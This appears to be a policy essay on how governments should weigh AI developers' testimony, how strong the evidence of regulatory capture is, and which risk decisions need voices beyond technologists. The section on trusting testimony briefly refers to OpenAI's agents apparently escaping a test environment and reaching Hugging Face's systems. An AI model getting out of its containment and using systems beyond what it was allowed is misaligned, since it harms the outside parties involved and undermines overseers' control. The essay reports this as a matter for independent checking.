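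The argument is much weaker against the wait. If a new model makes research much faster, the developer with the best model loses the most by not using it, and its rivals get time to catch up. A developer that has fallen behind would gain from the rule. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so a cynic could read the November essay as an attempt to slow Google down. That explanation fits the September essay less well, because Amodei published it a month before those releases began.

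Amodei supports three bills on chip exports, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security proposals, which lawmakers may add to this year's defence bill. He may have good security reasons, but the bills would burden Anthropic so little that officials can't judge his sincerity from his support.

Officials can look for better evidence in what a company does when no law requires it. In September, Infobae pointed out that Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outsiders watch it, but not to slowing down alone. The criticism was fair then but is weaker now that the company has delayed its next model and moved staff from capabilities to safety work. Anthropic gives up less by delaying than it seems to, because smaller-scale research continues. It had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so it could afford to wait. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day of the announcement,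 although they were recovering from a fall the week before.

The details of a company's proposals also help show whether it only wants protection. A company that did would ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

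OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that included outside audits and incident reporting. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the company has since proposed both itself. He offers two sympathetic explanations: OpenAI may have objected to a state making the rules, or to the bill's details. OpenAI has supported several state safety measures since then, which is weak evidence against the first.

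But its president, Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group was spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said the donation was personal. The New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. Six weeks after the Reuters article, Brockman signed the essay calling for limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may favour limits in principle but oppose most actual rules, and his next donations would help show which.

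Another test is whether a company would accept examiners it didn't choose. Hot Air claims that the groups likely to audit developers are too close to Anthropic. Its accusations about personal ties are unverified, but lawmakers can address the general concern by barring organisations that take money from developers from auditing them. If Anthropic supported such a ban, the accusation would be much weaker.

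### Developers disagree with one another

A government that hears from only one developer could easily mistake that company's view for the industry's. Jensen Huang thinks companies can pace themselves without regulation. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers train on, so it could lose sales from both a slowdown and the export bills. Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord, but his company, Meta, joined OpenAI in opposing SB 1047, according to *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026). Meta has also not signed the Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic did sign.

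Altman is hard to place on either side. On 15 September he made the same argument as Huang at a conference in San Francisco, The Straits Times reported. Lehane, his policy chief, told reporters in Washington the same day that OpenAI would support a law against catastrophic risks, so an official could have reported either position as OpenAI's.

Agreement between rivals isn't always independent either. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" after the September essay, but Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres (International Business Times, *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*).

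Employees can tell officials things that their executives leave out. In July 2026, staff of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of a real risk that AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They said that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole industry, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

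In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures the day after it came out. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees weren't defying management by signing. thezvi thinks the letter shows that many employees are terrified of what might happen next, but he also praises its moderate wording, which allowed people to sign without agreeing on how great the danger is. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many staff want governments to prepare, but weaker evidence of how frightened they are.

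Other disputes have been sharper. Jacob Coxon accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September. A few weeks later, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used OpenAI's Slack messages to describe an internal conflict at the company.

Korbak and colleagues argue in their open letter that safety staff see risks before anyone else, and that their own dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a personal stake in how people see those dismissals, and many employees probably own shares in their employers. Still, a researcher who watched a test fail can describe it more precisely than a chief executive who read a summary. Officials should ask to hear from both.

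### Which testimony should officials trust?

Officials can give the most weight to a developer's account of something it has observed, especially if the account is embarrassing. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that the agents at Hugging Face were its own, and Hugging Face could check the admission against its own records. If OpenAI says it has since repaired its test environment, someone outside the company needs to test that claim by trying to escape from the environment.

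Governments need to read developers' written risk reports with more care. According to thezvi, Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports often contain alarming or embarrassing facts, but a company could choose to write one that satisfied the law and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic has a document for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and a separate safety policy of its own. An agency could ask for the document that staff follow in their daily work.

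Developers know a lot about whether a rule is practical, but they can exaggerate its burden to avoid it, or play down the burden if the rule will hurt their rivals more. Officials can ask several companies with different interests. If Anthropic, Google and a small developer all say that a definition is unworkable, it probably is. A trial is even better evidence. For example, an outside evaluator who sees the records of Anthropic's 14-day wait could measure how much work it delays and how often staff ask for exceptions.

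Forecasts are harder to check. Amodei knows more than most people about what AI agents can do, but his warning about the internet also depends on how well other companies defend their computers. Independent security specialists may know as much about that as he does. A chief executive may also overstate a danger to make his product sound powerful, or understate it to avoid losing customers. Officials can ask him which test results would change his estimate, then look at those results when they come in.

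A developer's recommendations deserve to be heard, but they deserve no more weight than those of other informed people with a stake. Anthropic's engineers can tell Congress how a 90-day wait would affect their research, but they don't know better than others how long patients should wait for a new medicine in exchange for a smaller risk of disaster. Amodei himself wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

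## Does industry's presence bend policy, and how good is the evidence?

Officials can question developers carefully and still end up with rules that suit the companies better than the public. Critics call this regulatory capture, and they have applied the term to summits, advisory councils, hearings and voluntary pledges. There is good evidence that AI companies get more access to officials than other groups do, but it is much less clear whether that access has made policy worse.

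### What a capture claim has to prove

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and that resulted from industry's influence on policymakers. Companies that persuade a ministry to adopt a better safety test have therefore influenced policy without capturing it, and a bad law that a legislature writes without industry's help isn't capture either.

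It is hard to prove that industry's presence bends policy, because people want different things from AI policy. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation should achieve and heard 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Whether someone thinks a strict licensing law would harm the public or protect it may depend on whether they care more about innovation or safety.

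It is hard to show that lobbying changed a policy, because much lobbying is private and officials might have made the same decision anyway. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed, illustrates both problems. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that the industry cooperated with the federal testing centre but resisted this bill, which covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models.

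Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Some academics and members of Congress had also opposed the bill. A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. To call the veto regulatory capture, a critic would have to show that SB 1047 would have done more good than harm, and that Newsom would have signed it if the companies had not opposed it.

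The theory also has two versions that make opposite predictions. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep out new competitors. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which companies weaken or block rules. Both happen, but a critic who accepts both can interpret anything a company does as an attempt at capture. The critic can say that a company supports a licensing law to block competitors or opposes it to escape oversight. The critic can avoid this problem by saying in advance which outcome would count as capture.

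### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European organisations. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The examples below are hypothetical but follow what the interviewees described.

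| Channel | Interviews | What companies do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | A developer's workshop for officials covers fake images but not police or military uses of AI |
| Advocacy | 13 | Make their case to officials directly | A lobbyist invites congressional staff to a dinner with engineers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence the researchers whom officials consult | A professor on an advisory panel relies on a company's computers for her own research |
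| Information management | 9 | Choose which facts officials see | A company tells a council about its successes but not where its training data came from |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefit from officials' admiration | A minister repeats a famous executive's views because he wants to be seen with him |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence news coverage | A developer co-hosts a news outlet's conference on AI policy |

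Agenda-setting is easiest to see in the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eight months later, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish similar documents. One interviewee thought that announcements like Anthropic's in effect set the agenda for regulation. The order of events fits that view, but it doesn't show that the public lost anything. The public probably gained if the alternative was no safety policies at all, but may have lost if the alternative was a law.

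Keeping the discussion technical is a subtler form of agenda-setting. A former congressional staffer compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The military has more statistics and can always produce new ones, so the critic loses even when the real question is whether to fight. Similarly, a meeting about how to score a dangerous-capability test may leave no time to ask who should decide what happens when a model fails. It also leaves a trade union or a patients' group with little to contribute.

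Academic capture can affect even the industry's critics. At a conference on fairness in AI, one interviewee asked a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Their affiliation doesn't mean the company changed their opinions. A company can also support researchers who already agree with it, so that officials hear from those researchers more often than from others.

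Information overload, or giving officials more material than they can read, came up in only one interview. The experts were more worried about what companies leave out.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and in one of them an economist said such barriers mean little when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy at the time.

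These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up as important. They don't measure how often companies use it or how well it works. The table may also have reminded people of channels they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The interviews took place before Donald Trump returned to office and before Dario Amodei asked Congress for powers to block models, so they may describe the politics of 2026 poorly.

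### Capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count instances of regulatory capture. They used earlier research and media reports to list 27 patterns of capture in five categories. They then chose 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. They marked every pattern they found in each article, for a total of 249 cases.

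Two categories came up most often:

- **Discourse and epistemic influence** covers attempts to affect how people think and talk about regulation.
- **Elusion of law** covers breaches and disputed interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law.

The most common arguments for the companies' position were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach.

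The study is a useful catalogue of tactics and arguments, but its count can't measure their effect. Journalists write about conflict, and they cover companies most when those companies are lobbying hard, as they were at all four events. A count of capture patterns also leaves out the times companies lobbied and lost. For example, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models despite industry opposition.

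Some of the patterns are also far from capture in the usual sense. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but it hasn't necessarily influenced a regulator. Officials' arguments are hard to trace to the companies. When JD Vance criticised regulation at the Paris summit, he might have been repeating executives' views or might have held them anyway. Birhane and colleagues describe industry and governments as joining forces, which would fit either explanation.

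A lobbying document can be good evidence because it lets readers compare what a company asked for with what changed. In 2023 TIME magazine obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, which argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Readers still can't be sure that OpenAI's paper caused the change, because other companies had lobbied for similar things, and some officials may simply have found the argument convincing.

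### Who testifies in the US Senate?

Hearings are much better documented than dinners. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, on themes such as journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach recorded who they were, then examined the stories they told about AI's past, present and future and how they used those stories to argue for particular rules.

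Leach found that the speakers overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They presented some kinds of regulation as sensible and others as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Leach worries that senators will come to share these assumptions before they have heard serious alternatives. In an older example she takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, farm workers in California sued over a publicly funded tomato-picking machine that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Many people dismissed them as opponents of progress, so their losses got little consideration.

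"Overwhelmingly" overstates industry's share of the witnesses, though. About nine of the 21 worked for technology companies when they testified, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of three start-ups that sold tools for detecting deepfakes. Another three had previously been at OpenAI or Meta and came largely to warn senators about the industry. The rest were five academics, three representatives of news and media organisations, and a state election official. Industry's share was larger at the three hearings on general rules for AI, where five of the nine witnesses were executives.

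Testifying before Congress also doesn't guarantee results. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Congress adopted neither proposal. The hearings are good evidence of which ideas senators heard, but a researcher would need to compare the testimony with later bills to find out which ideas senators adopted.

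### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also influence the rules through the safety techniques they develop. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people use technology to reduce the burden the law places on them. They may avoid a law, as the designers of file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright, or try to change it, usually by lobbying.

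Yew and Judge think AI companies can do both with techniques meant to protect people. In their example of avoidance, Google told officials during negotiations over the European AI Act that privacy-protecting technology should be a priority, and that using it would make it hard to prove that training data met the law's requirements or to give regulators direct access to the data. The technology may still protect users.

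They describe three safety practices that could help companies change the law:

- **Releasing open models** can support a request for an exemption, on the grounds that outside researchers benefit.
- **Evaluations** can make voluntary promises look sufficient. A typical promise is "if our model can do this, then we will add that safeguard". The company also becomes the authority on how to test.
- **Alignment techniques** can make safety look automatic. That hides the people who do the work and blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong.

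Their main example of the second practice is the argument that testing is too new for detailed laws. Amodei made this argument about SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help risk evaluations mature. The argument has some merit. If an agency had written one cybersecurity test into law in 2024, it might have ignored how much longer newer models can spend reasoning before they answer, which greatly affects their scores.

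But testing will never be finished, so the same argument could postpone a law forever. Officials can ask the company which results would convince it that it was time for a law. Amodei has since stopped arguing for delay and now wants Congress to require tests.

Yew and Judge explain how a useful technique could also serve a company's legal interests, which is worth knowing before a meeting. They don't measure how often this has weakened a law, and they don't say that the techniques fail to protect people.

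### What do companies spend on lobbying and elections?

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic's reported spending rose from $720,000 to slightly more than $3 million over the same period. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, but that covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and child safety. The reports list the topics and the institutions a company contacted, but not how much it spent on each topic or what its lobbyists asked for.

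Counts of people and meetings are more informative. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The total number of these lobbyists had more than doubled from the year before. In Brussels, 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Wei and colleagues also cite published reports that many companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, so we can't tell from a count of meetings what the companies asked for.

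Election spending is larger than lobbying spending. The Brockmans' $25 million gift to Leading the Future was more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and another of the group's main donors, announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want safeguards on AI. Some of the spending therefore cancels out, and the total doesn't show which direction it pushes policy.

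Companies with money and access don't always get the policies they want. In May 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to accept the ban. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts that the plan failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support. She wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy first. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

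The industry was divided over the ban, which Amodei had publicly opposed. Lobbying for it seemed to have failed in July, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Whether the lobbying appears to have worked therefore depends on when it is judged. Any link between spending and results would also be hard to interpret, since companies have most reason to spend when they expect to lose.

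### Could safety rules themselves be captured?

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, worries instead that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. He thinks the potential for this kind of capture is enormous, and that people who want safety rules have paid too little attention to it. He describes the harms it could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing it.

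His concern is reasonable, since a safety rule can be both well-meant and profitable. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the bans removed their legal competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is a useful warning about who else might want a rule, but it can't settle whether the rule is good, since the Baptists could be right about alcohol even if the bootleggers profited from the bans.

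Evidence that AI companies have captured safety rules is scarce, partly because there have been few binding rules to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, says that large technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. It also predicts pressure from many other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers and media companies.

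Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also opposes most new laws on AI but expects companies like Google to shape them. He argues that a favourable clause could be worth millions to one company and cost each user a few pennies, so the company will pay for lawyers and the users won't. He prefers general laws against fraud and negligence, which judges can apply to any technology.

However, the same reasoning also counts against Dickinson's conclusion. A company can also pay lawyers to block a rule that would cost it millions and protect each user a little. If organised interests usually win, they may be as responsible for the absence of a law as for its presence. General law also acts mostly after someone has been harmed, which is a serious weakness if the harm is a pandemic.

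### Who makes the accusation?

People also accuse others of capture to stop rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist) and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All three have had an interest in fewer restrictions on open models. David Sacks's complaint about Amodei's proposals is a more recent case. Andreessen Horowitz has itself tried to influence policy on a large scale as a major funder of Leading the Future.

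Accusations of regulatory capture can be effective. Wei and colleagues cite *Framing disruption* (2021), Laura Adler's study of how companies like Uber entered Boston's taxi market. She found that talk of regulatory capture helped make deregulation look legitimate. It was easier to argue for exempting the newcomers from the city's rules if people already believed those rules existed to protect taxi owners.

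The accusers may still be right. A start-up that would lose money under a licensing law may be the first to notice that the law protects OpenAI. Officials can ask the start-up the same questions they would ask OpenAI, such as which clause causes the harm, who asked for it, and what wording would protect the public without protecting the company.

### Which claims have the best evidence?

The claims about industry influence fall into a rough order, from the best supported to the worst:

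1. **Companies have more access than other groups.** Lobbying records and registers of meetings show this directly, at least for Washington and Brussels in 2023.
2. **Companies influence what officials discuss.** Experts agree widely on this, and the way company safety policies turned into the Seoul commitments supports them.
3. **Companies have changed the wording of particular rules.** OpenAI's paper on the European law is good evidence for one case. Nobody has shown how common such cases are.
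4. **Those changes harmed the public.** This usually depends on a disputed view of what the public needs, and on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.
5. **Companies have captured AI policy as a whole.** Most of the experts in the best-known study of the subject did not believe this of the United States in 2024, and nothing since then has tested it properly.

The claim that developers use safety rules to shut out competitors also ranks near the bottom for strength of evidence. The theory behind it is respectable, but the best evidence so far is of companies trying to weaken or avoid rules.

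An older kind of study could test the third claim much better. Tran and colleagues cite *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments. They compared each proposed rule with its final version to see whether it had moved in the direction commenters wanted. Only businesses had a clear influence on the final rules.

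A researcher could do the same for AI in four steps:

1. Collect every draft of a set of AI rules or standards, including some that companies cared little about.
2. List each change that anyone asked for, from developers, universities, unions and rights groups.
3. Have people who don't know who made each request judge whether it would help or harm the public.
4. Check which requests the officials accepted.

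If officials often accepted harmful requests from developers but rejected equally harmful ones from others, that would be strong evidence of capture. If they mostly accepted helpful requests, whoever made them, the developers' influence would look more like a result of expertise. The judges would still disagree about what helps the public, but the researcher could report how much they disagreed. The study would also miss requests that executives made in informal conversations, unless officials had recorded them.

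## Which decisions cannot be left to technologists?

Technical knowledge would not be enough to settle some questions about AI, even if no company ever influenced policy for its own benefit. An impartial engineer can estimate how likely an accident is, but cannot determine on technical grounds whether other people should have to live with the danger.

### One expected death a year

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that would help hospitals catch infections earlier and save ten lives a year. The developer's testers estimate a one-in-10,000 chance each year that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths from such attacks is 1/10,000 × 10,000, or one a year.

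Saving ten lives for each one lost looks worthwhile, but one death a year is only an average. There would be no deaths in almost every year and 10,000 in one terrible year.

Safety regulators disagree about how much worse a risk is when it could kill many people at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive said in 2001 that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its yearly chance is above one in 5,000. Scaled proportionally to 10,000 deaths, that limit becomes one in a million. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites tightens with the square of the number of deaths, so its limit for 10,000 deaths is one in 100 billion. Neither country wrote its rule for AI, but the model would fail both. No experiment could show which rule is right, because they differ in how much extra weight they give to many deaths at once.

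| Question | What technical knowledge can help to settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Should society accept the risk? | How likely an attack is, and how far a safeguard would reduce it | Whether saving ten lives a year is worth it |
| Who bears it? | Which places an attack could reach | Whether it is fair to expose the people there |
| Who gains? | Which patients would benefit | Whether those who profit should compensate those at risk |
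| Did the people exposed consent? | Whether they could avoid the risk | Whether a vote in parliament counts as their consent |
| How far should anyone trust the estimate? | The likely range of error | How cautious to be while the error remains |

The estimate itself is uncertain. Testers would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the yearly chance was no higher than one in 10,000, so they have to rely on assumptions about attackers instead. If there is a 10% chance that those assumptions are wrong and the true yearly chance is one in 100, the expected deaths rise to 10.9 a year (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100), more than the ten lives saved.

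Real experts disagree by much more than that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends or cripples humanity at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about a similar outcome, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If a minister asks only one technologist for the probability, the answer will depend heavily on which one she asks.

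In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but considered developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks.

At present, developers mostly decide how much risk is acceptable, often without stating their limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that doesn't state a limit still sets one when it decides which safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't see that limit or argue with it.

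### Pielke, Jasanoff, and Collins and Evans

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke considers what role an expert should play by comparing advisers to people helping a visitor choose a restaurant. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which places are open. An "issue advocate" recommends one restaurant. An "honest broker" sets out all the choices and lets the visitor pick.

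Pielke thinks the right role for an adviser depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so information about its path more or less settles what to do. In a debate about abortion, people disagree about values, and more science won't produce agreement. Repairing a flaw that lets AI agents into hospital computers is like the tornado case, while releasing the model in the example is closer to the abortion debate. Pielke worries most about advisers who argue for a preferred policy while claiming only to report the science.

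Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, doubts that advisers can neatly separate science from politics. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined committees that advised US regulators on chemicals, food and drugs. Their members constantly had to make judgements that were partly scientific and partly political, such as how much evidence from animals was enough to call a chemical dangerous to people. She later argued that experts exercise power on the public's behalf and so must answer to the public. In "Technologies of Humility" (2003), she urged officials to ask who had framed the problem, who was vulnerable, and who would win or lose.

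Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists, were more worried that the public's role in technical questions might have no limit. Their article "The Third Wave of Science Studies" (2002) proposes that expertise should depend on experience rather than on qualifications. One of their examples is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, whose land received fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Government scientists made mistakes because they ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep graze on the hills. On this view, the farmers belonged in the technical discussion because they were experts despite having no formal qualifications, while other citizens should have their say on the political questions.

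Jasanoff replied in 2003 that this division comes too late, because somebody has already decided what the technical question is. In the example, Collins and Evans would bring in nurses and security specialists to improve the one-in-10,000 estimate. Jasanoff would ask why the developer counted deaths but not lost jobs, and who agreed to that. Pielke would ask for more choices than release or refusal, such as a version only hospitals can use, and Jasanoff could then ask who drew up his list.

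Collins and Evans offer the most practical way to decide whom to invite to a technical meeting, but Jasanoff is right that the first political decision comes earlier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same thing in ordinary risk management, where the planning stage, before anyone tests a model, determines which harms get attention, whom the organisation consults, and how much risk counts as acceptable.

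### The scientists at Asilomar

Biologists faced this problem in February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and about 16 journalists also attended. The year before, Paul Berg, the main organiser, had led a call for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments, so the scientists were deciding whether to restart their own work.

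They agreed to resume most of it but ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes from very dangerous germs. The resumed work would have safeguards that became stricter as the estimated danger rose, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, based on this plan.

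The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, which made it much easier to reach agreement in less than four days. But the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the conference, was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the Asilomar meeting had allowed research to go ahead safely and had earned the public's trust. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers had reduced a broad social question to one about laboratory safety. Jasanoff and two colleagues made a similar objection in 2015, when scientists proposed Asilomar as a model for decisions about gene editing.

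The research has caused no known public health disaster, which supports Berg on safety. It doesn't refute Kennedy, because the same safeguards would have worked as well if a wider group had chosen them. Luck may also have contributed to the good record, since nobody in 1975 knew how dangerous the experiments were.

### What technologists don't know

A wider group can also provide better information, because each of the groups below knows things that a developer's staff would struggle to learn on their own.

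| Group | What its members know | A question they could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | How people use a tool on a busy shift | May a nurse overrule an AI system without asking a manager? |
| Firms that use AI | Which services depend on a model | How much notice should a developer give before it shuts a model down? |
| Security and public health officials | How attackers behave, and how many patients hospitals can absorb | Should a model that could help design a germ wait until laboratories can detect the result? |
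| Lawyers | How an injured person gets a remedy | Who has to prove what when software rejects someone's application for a flat? |
| People in countries without frontier developers | Local languages and weak points | Must a developer test its safeguards in Amharic before selling in Ethiopia? |

Workers had almost no place at the early summits, but some governments have begun to include them. The British government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel is meant to draw on frontline public servants. Its chair explains in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) that public bodies struggle to test language models partly because they lack examples of questions answered well. A benefits adviser could supply examples that an AI engineer probably couldn't.

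Workers also face harms that a safety test doesn't measure. In a report, Ireland's National Economic and Social Council expected AI job losses to fall hardest on women and younger workers, according to The Irish Times' *AI job losses in Ireland likely to hit women and ‘younger workers’* (2026). An economist can forecast that pattern, but the people who would lose their jobs know better what retraining or notice would help them.

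Lawyers notice different gaps than technologists do. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* discusses a British parliamentary report on AI and human rights, which found that people often don't know that AI played a part in a decision about them or that they can challenge the decision. Even if a model passes every accuracy test, people may have no way to appeal decisions made with it.

Countries without a frontier developer have the least influence over how companies build models. According to Mail.ru's Russian-language summary, a UN panel of 40 AI experts says in its first report that many developing countries are in effect excluded from the process, and that models tend to support only a few of the world's 7,000 or more languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in a language its testers don't speak, and local researchers would be well placed to notice the failure.

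### Seven large companies ask for a voice

Firms that use AI systems in their own work or products, known as deployers, have organised faster than the other groups. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. In an open letter, they said corporate America had been "left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

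John Bailey, the council's adviser, told Mills that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. He also warned that abruptly shutting down a model after an accident could create new dangers for companies that had built it into critical systems. An AI researcher might see a shutdown as the safe choice without knowing that an airline needed the model to schedule its crews.

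Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* makes the same case for hospitals and payroll providers, which are responsible for failures in systems they can't fully inspect. Regulators could require developers to pass on incident reports, which would involve little dispute about values.

These companies have been only partly left out. They were not at the White House meeting on 3 December, but JPMorgan had other ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was already recruiting from more than 40 companies in banking, energy, water and other critical services for a group that would share information about AI risks with the government, according to CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. Axios (2025) reported that eight technology companies, including Salesforce and Docusign, had also formed an AI Integrators Council in June 2025.

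The Deployer Council gives officials new information, but it adds less to the range of interests they hear from. General Motors can explain what happens to a factory when a model stops working, but its managers can't speak for the assembly workers on how many jobs to automate, because the managers may gain from a choice that costs the workers their pay. All seven members are also very large, so a small clinic that relies on the same model has no seat.

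The non-profit Partnership on AI chose a broader membership for its own committee on business uses of AI. Its *Enterprise AI* lists leaders from JPMorgan, Mastercard and Intuit, but also from the Future of Privacy Forum and the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The Deployer Council could similarly add unions and patients' groups, though its members would then find it harder to agree on a common position.

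### Asking the public

Governments and companies have also tried consulting people who represent only themselves. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that the organisers of a citizens' assembly typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people, then choose the members by lottery from those who accept. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject and make recommendations. The lottery keeps lobbyists from choosing the members, although people without the time or interest may still decline the invitation.

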